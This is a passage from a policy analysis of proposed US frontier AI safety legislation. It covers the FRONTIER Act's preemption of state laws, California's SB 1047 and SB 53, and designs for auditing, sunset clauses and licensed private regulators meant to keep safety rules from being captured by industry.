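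Trahan defended the trade in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*: "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard". She regarded preemption without such a standard as a moratorium. She also argued that the preemption's expiry, which she expected in December 2029, would make Congress examine whether the law was working. Congress had never had to do this with Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

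Labor, advocacy groups and House Democrats objected to the draft. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO labor federation, said any attempt "to tie the hands of states" in protecting workers was unacceptable. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called it "a generational mistake" because state lawmakers had acted as a backstop while Congress stalled. Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

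On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze. They predicted that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The risk was real because no existing federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody knew how judges would read it. Bullock expected them to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law had put beyond the states' control. By the same reasoning, a state rule on chatbots for children might be struck down if companies could obey it only by training their models differently.

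Trahan's own office named a California law that the draft would override, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly also override a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

### Dividing the draft

Obernolte and Trahan divided the draft into separate bills. A single bill might have gone to eight House committees, any of which could have delayed it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, gives two incompatible counts of the bills. In one, 11 bills cleared the House Science Committee in July and a separate bill contained the safety rules, which makes 12. In the other, the whole draft became 11 bills, and only those assigned to the Science Committee cleared it. A list of the bills would settle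 the count, but Saxena doesn't give one. In both versions, the research and education measures moved ahead without the safety rules, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The division shows that much of the original package could be separated. A committee could approve research money without voting to override state laws. But the main trade, federal safety duties in exchange for preemption, stayed in a single bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with two more representatives from each party. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces might be recombined for a vote in December.

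The bill changed developers' duties as well as the preemption clause. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish safety plans and undergo a yearly audit. Only the very largest developers would need a licensed verification organization.

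The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. It would also bar the rest of the government, including the president, from restricting a model on that ground by any other means. Companies had a recent reason to value such a limit. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone.

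### What the July clause would displace

According to Capitol Releases, seven weeks of feedback on the FRONTIER Act narrowed its preemption of state law. The June draft covered nearly everything a developer did before releasing a model. The July clause covers only what developers disclose, who audits them and which incidents they report, and only where these concern catastrophic risk. It does not preempt state laws that protect minors, rules for the people and companies that use AI systems, or laws that apply to everyone.

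According to Trahan's summary, the clause is aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. This is close to what Bullock calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws on a subject only when it adopts strong federal rules on the same subject. He thought this would be "a very reasonable compromise". It would also address objections from some of the bill's other critics, since ARI, Carson's group, includes narrow and conditional preemption in its own blueprint for a federal law.

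In one respect, though, the July clause is harsher than the June one. The full text in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets no end date for preemption. Some later coverage still describes a three-year limit. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, complaining about the Frontier bill that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His complaint applies more strongly to a clause that lasts until Congress repeals it.

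The clause also protects companies that have no federal duties. It defines a developer as anyone who builds or trains an AI model, but the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. A company that trained a dangerous model with less computing power would not have to file a federal safety report, and no state could require one. A frontier developer with less than $1 billion in AI spending would be exempt from the federal audit, and no state could require an audit either. The official in charge could widen this gap by raising the federal thresholds by rule. Limiting preemption to the companies and duties that the federal law covers would close the gap without weakening the national standard.

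### Applying the tests

Under the package test, the FRONTIER Act has to improve on the state laws it would displace, and it probably does improve on those laws as they stand. The California, New York and Illinois laws contain nearly identical transparency rules, and Bullock points out that companies can satisfy California's by publishing very little, citing xAI, whose safety plan describes its precautions only in general terms. A federal department could set minimum requirements for such plans. Illinois lets companies pay their own auditors and gives its officials no explicit power to write detailed audit rules, so auditors may compete to be lenient. The federal bill would have the Commerce Department license the verification organizations and write rules on conflicts of interest.

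The comparison is less favorable if the baseline includes laws that states have not yet written. Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good, mainly because it would block state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks might be greater and legislators more willing to act. That concern is greater with a clause that has no end date.

A supporter of preemption could answer that the states will not be free to legislate even if Congress does nothing. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Fiefia requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Still, three states have passed frontier AI laws, and Fiefia plans to try again.

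The with-and-without test, applied to preemption alone, compares federal duties that replace state laws with the same duties operating alongside them. The Commerce Department could license verification organizations, suspend models and receive incident reports whether or not California had its own law, so the benefits of these provisions count in favor of preemption only if Congress would refuse to enact them without it.

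Preemption would save companies the expense of following overlapping rules. It might also make the federal audits work better, because few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer and an additional state audit could take up their time without finding anything new. Analysts could check this by asking auditors how much the two audits would overlap. Even without preemption, states could avoid much of the duplication by accepting the federal audit in place of their own.

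A hypothetical calculation shows how much state laws would have to achieve to outweigh the savings. Suppose preemption saves five large developers $10 million each a year, or $50 million in total, and that a disaster would cost $10 billion. The clause fails the with-and-without test if the current and future state laws it displaces would lower the yearly chance of that disaster by more than half a percentage point beyond what the federal duties achieve. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.005 percentage points. Nobody has measured the effect of these laws, so people who agree about the compliance costs can still disagree about the clause.

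The best-feasible test depends on which other versions Congress would pass. On almost any estimate, a clause that expires, or one limited to developers with federal duties, looks better than the July clause. A legislator should therefore ask Obernolte and the companies whether they would really abandon the bill over those changes.

### What each side would count

Defenders of uniform rules and defenders of state laws would put different entries in the calculation, even if they used the same test.

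| Effect | Defender of uniform rules | Defender of state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | One set of plans, audits and reports costs less than several | The savings are small while the state laws are nearly identical |
| Current protection | Federal officials have more staff and can set minimum standards | Some developers would have no safety duties at all |
| Future laws | Companies avoid conflicting or badly written rules | The public loses the rules that states would have adopted as risks grew |
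| Experience | A mistake by one large state can affect the whole country | States try out rules that Congress can copy |
| Who decides | Voters in other states have no say in California's rules | Residents lose protection that their own legislature chose |

One of the best arguments for a national standard is about who decides. If companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects, legislators in Sacramento partly govern people in Utah, who cannot vote them out. Defenders of state laws can reply that people in Utah may also benefit from California's rules, and that a dangerous model can harm Californians wherever its developer is based. They can also cite the June draft as evidence that state experiments work, because some of its transparency provisions are copied almost word for word from California's SB 53.

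Other entries depend on which state laws the clause would reach. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. It counted 131 state AI laws enacted that year, while the FRONTIER Act is aimed at three. About $561 billion of the estimate is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the association's own assumptions. Because tax revenue is largely a transfer, a net benefit calculation should instead count the additional goods and services that AI produced, minus the cost of producing them.

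CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a more concrete example at a panel on December 1. He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. This conflict could burden companies, particularly small ones. But the FRONTIER Act expressly lets states keep age verification rules, so its preemption clause would not resolve the conflict.

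Defenders of state laws also have to give less weight to the future laws they count, because those laws might never pass or might do harm.

### What the November election changed

Before the November election, any federal AI bill needed the approval of Republican leaders in both houses, which made a law without preemption unlikely. Defenders of trading preemption for safety duties could reasonably say that Congress would not enact the duties alone. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate in January 2027. Democrats will then be able to choose which bills reach a vote.

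On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she calls "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave more protective ones in place. Politico reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

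Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA) published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day. The bill would require safety plans and incident reports, and would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" and Maloy welcomes the room it leaves for Utah's own safeguards. Maloy's support is evidence against the claim that no Republican will accept safety duties without broad preemption, though one sponsor's support is little indication of how other Republicans would vote.

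They will need other Republicans. Most Senate bills require 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats are four short. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, at least 11 more than Democrats have there. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore predicts that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The House may now pass a bill with floor preemption, but House passage alone would not make enactment feasible.

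The election also made new state laws more likely if no federal bill passes, because Democrats will hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments. Defenders of state laws therefore have less reason to trade them away, and companies have more reason to accept strict federal duties in return for uniform rules. But floor preemption would remove much of what the companies were bargaining for, because they would still have to follow the strictest states' laws.

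It would also leave courts or officials with the difficult question of whether to compare state and federal laws as packages or measure by measure. Suppose a state allows companies 15 days to report an incident, as Fiefia's bill did, while the federal law allows 72 hours, but the state requires reports of many more kinds of incident. A judge who compares the laws as packages might find the state's more protective and uphold all of it, while one who compares them measure by measure would strike down the state's deadline and keep its broader list. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would make that decision. The full text of Trahan's bill might answer that, but she had not released it by late November. A clause stating that the stricter of any two requirements applies would avoid most such disputes.

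Beyer and his colleagues released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. At the December 1 panel, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. A legislator who holds out for a bill that spares stricter state laws may therefore wait a long time for federal audits and emergency powers. But the state frontier laws remain in place while she waits, so the delay harms the public less than it would if there were no safety law.

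## Designs that separate sound measures from captured ones

Legislators who can't measure a clause's effects can still make a bad clause easier to find and remove. They can cut it before the vote, give it an end date, exempt the firms it would shut out, or change who checks whether the law is working. Companies can use most of these tools too, sometimes against the measures that bind them.

### What California took out

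California's legislature has passed two frontier AI bills by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some costly modified versions | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers above $500 million in yearly revenue |
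| Safety plan | Required before training, with a redacted version published | Published, and the developer must follow it |
| Care and release | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | No such duty or ban |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down fully | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
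| Computing suppliers | Must identify customers who buy enough power to train a covered model | None |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

A developer that used $500 million of computing power to train a model could have faced a $50 million penalty for its first serious violation under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. SB 1047's larger penalties would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 also added requirements that developers publish a report with each new model and that the largest developers regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

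Anthropic judged SB 1047 measure by measure and then as a package. In July 2024, it asked the legislature for specific changes, including dropping a proposed state agency and limiting penalties imposed before any harm occurred. The legislature made many of them. On August 21, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill had improved so much that "we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he added that the company wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill.

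In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and asked a group of experts for advice.

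The complaint about large models can't explain what California removed, because SB 53 relies on the same computing threshold. The complaint about strict standards better explains why California dropped the release ban and the duty of care. A developer would have had to decide whether a general-purpose model posed an "unreasonable" risk before anyone had agreed on how to measure that risk. Someone who thinks this was unworkable can say that California removed a bad measure and kept the good ones.

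The same changes can also be read as capture that weakened the bill. The companies that would have paid for audits opposed the bill, and the version that became law doesn't require them. The longer deadline for incident reports is also hard to explain as removing a bad measure, since a developer can report an incident without solving any scientific problem. Removing audits also made the remaining fines less useful, as it would in the invented bill. Whistleblowers can only partly replace auditors, because they must risk their careers to report what they know.

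Later laws provide some evidence about which measures were unworkable. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in 2026, and the FRONTIER Act includes yearly audits and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. No legislature has yet revived SB 1047's broad release ban in the same form, though the federal bill would let officials suspend a model that posed an imminent risk. This suggests that audits were not a bad idea in general, but they may have been premature in 2024, when there were fewer qualified auditors. Companies opposed SB 1047, but so did some academics, who thought it would harm research and open models.

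When a legislator agrees to remove a measure because its opponents call it premature, she can write their objection into the law. If they say there aren't enough auditors, the law can fund training and require a new vote on audits in two years. A company can get around this by giving a reason that never expires, such as that the science is new.

Removing a clause can also show whether it was inseparable from the rest. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed its preemption clause before introducing the bill, and Rep. Trahan's office reports that the advocacy group Public Knowledge then supported it. The narrower clause therefore won at least one supporter, but a sponsor also needs to know whether it lost any votes.

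### When a court removes a part

A severability clause states that if a court strikes down one part of a law, the rest should remain in force. It protects sound measures in a law that also contains an unlawful one. Without it, a company has a better chance of escaping a valid duty by challenging another part of the law in court.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 required airlines to give hiring preference to workers who had lost their jobs at other airlines. It also let either house of Congress cancel the Labor Department's rules for the program, a kind of veto that the Supreme Court later held unconstitutional. The airlines argued that the hiring duty was therefore invalid too. In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), the Court disagreed because it thought Congress would have passed the duty without the veto.

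But severability can also break up a bargain. Suppose Congress overrides state incident-reporting laws in exchange for a federal reporting duty, and a court then strikes down the federal duty. If the rest of the law survives, companies have no reporting duty. Such a ruling is plausible because safety reports are a form of compelled speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and similar content.

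A legislator can prevent this by making the two halves of the bargain depend on each other. Preemption would end on any subject where the federal duty stopped having effect, whether because a court struck it down or an official suspended it. The other measures would remain severable. Companies could defeat this design by asking for an ordinary severability clause, which looks like harmless boilerplate, and challenging the duties after the law passes.

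### End dates

A sunset clause makes a measure expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Defenders of a bad measure then have to assemble a majority to keep it, instead of opponents having to assemble one to repeal it. This is particularly useful against an entry barrier, because the people it harms are hard to organize.

A sunset clause can end good measures too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that shared information about cyberattacks, and it had supporters in both parties. Congress still let it lapse on October 1, 2025, and took about six weeks to revive it.

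The choice of what should expire can matter more than the date. In the invented bill, the licence lowers the bill's value to the public by 25 a year, and the other measures add 70. Any measure with a sunset clause expires after three years and has a 40 percent chance of renewal. Over ten years, the bill is worth 450 with no sunset clause, an average of 261 if the whole bill expires, and an average of 555 if only the licence does. A company that wants to weaken the bill can therefore propose a sunset clause for the whole bill and present it as a reasonable precaution.

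The FRONTIER Act's sponsors dropped the June draft's three-year limit on preemption. The advocacy group ARI objected that the July bill was "permanently tying the hands of states". If only the preemption expired, the federal duties would stay in force and companies would have a reason to come back to Congress with an offer. This would work best if the law also required officials to collect evidence before the deadline. Otherwise, the companies might be the only ones with data when Congress decides whether to renew preemption.

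### What a revenue threshold changes

A size threshold is meant to stop safety rules from becoming entry barriers. If the duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue, as the heavier ones do in SB 53, a start-up can't blame compliance costs for keeping it out of the market. Anyone who still believes the law protects incumbents has to explain how it does so without imposing costs on newcomers.

One possible explanation is that large customers insist that every supplier have an audit, although the law requires it only of the biggest. Another is that a growing company might slow down or sell itself to a larger one to avoid crossing the threshold. For example, if the duties cost $10 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue, its revenue has to grow $50 million past the threshold to cover them. Phasing in the duties as revenue grows would reduce this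 problem.

A revenue threshold can also exempt a dangerous company, because a laboratory with rich investors can spend billions on training before it sells much. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a safety plan and a yearly audit only of developers that pass both its revenue test and its spending test. A laboratory that spent $3 billion over three years but earned $40 million, $10 million below the revenue threshold, would be exempt from both duties. The framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 instead covered developers that trained very large models and passed either a revenue or a spending test, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Changing "and" to "or" in the federal bill would cover this laboratory while still exempting developers with little revenue and little spending.

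The FRONTIER Act also allows the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security to raise the thresholds, but not to lower them. The official has to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower a computing threshold because they let developers build more capable models with the same computing power. A company could lobby the official for a higher threshold at every review, while anyone who wanted a lower one would have to go back to Congress. Letting the official move the thresholds in either direction would end this advantage, though companies could still try to influence the official.

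### Who chooses and pays the auditor

When companies hire the people who check on them, the checkers have a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how to change this comes from pollution regulation rather than AI. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, the law required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this system and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

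The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old system, in which they chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the rest, and a central fund paid those auditors a fixed fee. Independent agencies repeated the measurements at some factories, and in the second year the assigned auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference wasn't simply due to better auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations,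 or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

The reform was itself a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without central payment or repeat measurements. The reform may also work less well for AI. A second inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a developer's safety plan is adequate. Random assignment would also achieve little if only a few organizations could do the work and all of them wanted the developer to hire them later.

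The table compares the Gujarat reform with the FRONTIER Act's two outside checks: the compliance audit and the verification organization's assessment of the plan itself.

| Feature | Gujarat reform | Federal compliance auditor | Federal verification organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Random | The developer chooses | The developer chooses from licensed bodies |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central fund | The developer pays, but not according to the findings | The developer hires it, under federal conflict-of-interest rules |
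| Repeat checks | Independent agencies recheck some readings | No routine recheck | Officials may order an assessment to confirm the findings |
| Consequence of accuracy or error | Accuracy affects pay in the second year | No reward for accuracy | It can lose its licence for missing a failure |

The bill forbids a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids tying the auditor's payment to its findings. These rules prevent crude bribes, but the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor next year, and the current auditor knows this. A legislator could keep private auditors but have the Commerce Department assign them and collect their fees from developers.

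The rules for verification organizations are better. A verification organization must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't quietly ask for changes before officials see it. It can lose its licence if a model it approved proves inadequately protected, unless it identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But officials don't have to repeat any of the assessments. Requiring them to recheck a fixed share, chosen at random, would be harder to avoid than a power that a busy or sympathetic official might never use.

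State legislators have chosen other arrangements. Illinois' SB 315 requires audits but lets developers pay their own auditors. The 2025 version of AB 1405, a California bill, would make AI auditors enroll with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. Enrollment makes bad auditors easier to trace, but it doesn't change who hires them. California's SB 813, as originally introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have used a certificate as a defense in lawsuits over injury or damage. This would have given them a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Anthropic's draft, like AB 1405, relies on registration rather than licensing, although Baker Botts notes that its evaluators would have to review developers regularly.

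Lau and colleagues describe changes in Trahan's November revision to what auditors would examine and what states could do, but not to who hires the auditors. But because the revision would leave in place state laws that are more protective, a state might be able to assign auditors itself, which the July version would not allow for catastrophic risk.

The government could also do the checking itself. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews. His American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026 with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another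 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations.

Government reviewers don't depend on developers for their next contract. But under Gottheimer's bill, a developer may release its model if the agency misses its review deadline. Companies could therefore weaken the reviews without changing the law, by persuading Congress to fund too few reviewers. Making the developer wait until the review was finished would prevent this, but then a slow agency could keep a useful product off the market. Developer fees could pay for the reviewers if the law gave the money to the agency automatically.

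### Markets for private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, released an early proposal for government-licensed private regulators in 2019, before the bills that now use the idea. Under their proposal, the government sets an outcome, such as a low accident rate for driverless cars. It then licenses private companies that can show how they would achieve that outcome, and requires AI developers to buy the services of one of them.

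Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that a regulatory market would correct two failures. Governments lack the technical knowledge to turn a goal into detailed rules for AI, while industry standard-setters have that knowledge but don't answer to voters. In a regulatory market, elected governments would set the goals, and private regulators would compete to invent better methods of meeting them. For example, a private regulator of banks could build software that continuously tests samples of their transactions. Hadfield and Clark don't claim that the model suits every problem.

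Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make a similar case. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) praises the bill for licensing verification organizations instead of writing technical standards into law, where they might soon be out of date. Fathom, a nonprofit that has championed independent verification, also backs the bill and says it takes no corporate donations. That removes one reason to distrust its support, though an organization can also become attached to an idea it has spent years promoting.

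Metcalf objects that capture may move to the private regulators. They need developers as customers to stay in business, so competition might reward the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

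The reply is that the government, unlike the developers, can revoke a private regulator's licence. A regulator that attracts customers by being lenient may gain business at first and then lose the right to operate. Competition helps because officials can close a bad regulator while others remain to assess developers. If there is only one regulator, officials may feel obliged to keep it.

This reply works better for frequent harms than for rare ones. In an invented example, a lax regulator oversees five developers, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year. A strict regulator would have halved that chance. After five years, the lax regulator still has a 60 percent chance of a spotless record. Officials who wait for a disaster before revoking a regulator's licence will therefore often fail to notice that it is lax. The FRONTIER Act lets them revoke the licence earlier,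 for instance if the regulator departs from its approved plan or its methods become obsolete. But officials need technical skill to recognize either problem, and the shortage of such skill was part of the case for private regulators.

The government also has to choose a clear goal. Under the FRONTIER Act, the standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking precautions into account. ARI complains that this leaves the pre-release cost-benefit analysis of a dangerous model to companies that have a strong incentive to release it. The standard has the same weakness as the package test. Suppose a model has expected benefits of 500 and expected catastrophic losses of 400, and a safeguard costing 10 would reduce those losses to 100. The model meets the standard without the safeguard, even though adding it would bring a net gain of 290.

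A better standard would also require each safeguard whose benefits exceed its cost, and would limit the risk to people outside the company. Otherwise, a developer could justify endangering the public by pointing to its customers' gains, or make almost any model pass by exaggerating how useful it will be.

### Openness, expertise and other enforcers

Some people hope openness will prevent capture. If anyone can download and modify powerful AI models, no small group of companies controls the technology, and outside researchers can check what the companies tell regulators. Metcalf criticizes this remedy. A captured safety law might restrict open models, so openness is not a reliable way to prevent capture. Open models can also make some dangers worse, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. A legislator who exempts open models from a rule should check whether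 the exemption protects newcomers or merely lets a large company avoid the rule by publishing its model.

Wei and colleagues recommend more transparency and more technical expertise in government and civil society. They also recommend giving civil society independent funding and better access to policymakers. Metcalf doubts that transparency and public expertise would solve the problem. Publishing a list of lobbyists' meetings helps only if someone has the time to read it and the power to respond.

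Public experts can read the list, and officials with their own technical staff depend less on the companies' claims. But the government has to recruit these experts from a small field in which many have worked for AI companies or hope to. Better pay and limits on moving directly to a regulated company would help, although strict limits might discourage good people from joining. These remedies are useful even if they can't prevent capture, because they make it harder to achieve and to hide.

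Hadfield offers another reason to collect information, which applies even if the public doesn't read it. In 2023, she proposed a national registry of advanced AI models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) explains that developers would confidentially tell the government how they trained and tested their models, and what they knew about the risks. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as employers check that an applicant may legally work. If officials found a serious danger, they could stop most commercial use of the model by suspending its registration.

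A developer would find it harder to ignore the registry because customers would do much of the checking. But the entries would be confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials were examining them or just filing them, and a second body should therefore have access. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers, rather than individual models, to register. Privately held developers would have to name anyone who owned 5 percent or more of them, which could also reveal that an official or an auditor's employer had a stake.

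Both federal and state officials could enforce the bill against developers. State attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day, even if the company had won over federal officials. But a state's case would have to stop while a suit by the federal attorney general over the same violations was pending. An administration sympathetic to the company could therefore file its own case and settle it for very little. Congress could prevent this by letting the states object to a settlement and requiring a judge to decide whether it protected the public.

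### A procedure for reviewing a bill

No single tool can separate every good measure from every captured one, but a legislator can combine several in a review that takes days rather than years. The FRONTIER Act's protection for verification organizations is a useful test case because it could be either a necessary incentive or a favor. Under the House text, people who suffered losses in a catastrophe couldn't sue a licensed organization that had assessed the model. The only exception is death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack couldn't sue even if the organization had lied on purpose.

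1. List every separable measure, including exemptions, definitions and limits on other governments. The immunity clause belongs on the list even though it creates no safety duty. So do measures that appeared in earlier drafts. For example, FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protections among the June draft's requirements, but the July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan doesn't mention any. They may have gone into another of the bills, and somebody should check.

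2. Find out which measures depend on each other. Verification organizations might refuse to assess frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them, so the assessment duty may need some form of immunity. But immunity also reduces the organizations' reason to be careful. Ask potential verifiers and their insurers what protection they would need, and treat their answers as those of interested parties.

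3. Name who proposed each measure and who asked for changes to it. Sponsors can publish this information with the bill. If developers or verifiers asked for the immunity clause, get an independent estimate of its effects. If nobody will say where it came from, do the same.

4. Test what happens without the measure, and then with a narrower version. Verifiers might accept a cap on damages, or immunity that didn't cover deliberate lies. If they would still do the work, the broader immunity isn't necessary. Test related clauses together as well, because the immunity might be less harmful if officials had to recheck a random sample of assessments.

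5. Check the baseline, including the laws that the bill would displace. Without the clause, victims might be able to sue a negligent verifier under state law, though they could find it hard to win. Compare the clause with that right, and ask what states would probably do over the next few years if Congress did nothing.

6. Set a review date and decide in advance what evidence would justify renewal. The congressional watchdog's first report on the verification market is due within a year of enactment, possibly before any organization has finished an assessment. The immunity clause could instead expire five years after the first assessment, while the duty to have assessments continued. If verifiers still needed the protection, they would have to show Congress what insurance cost and how often their findings had survived an independent recheck.
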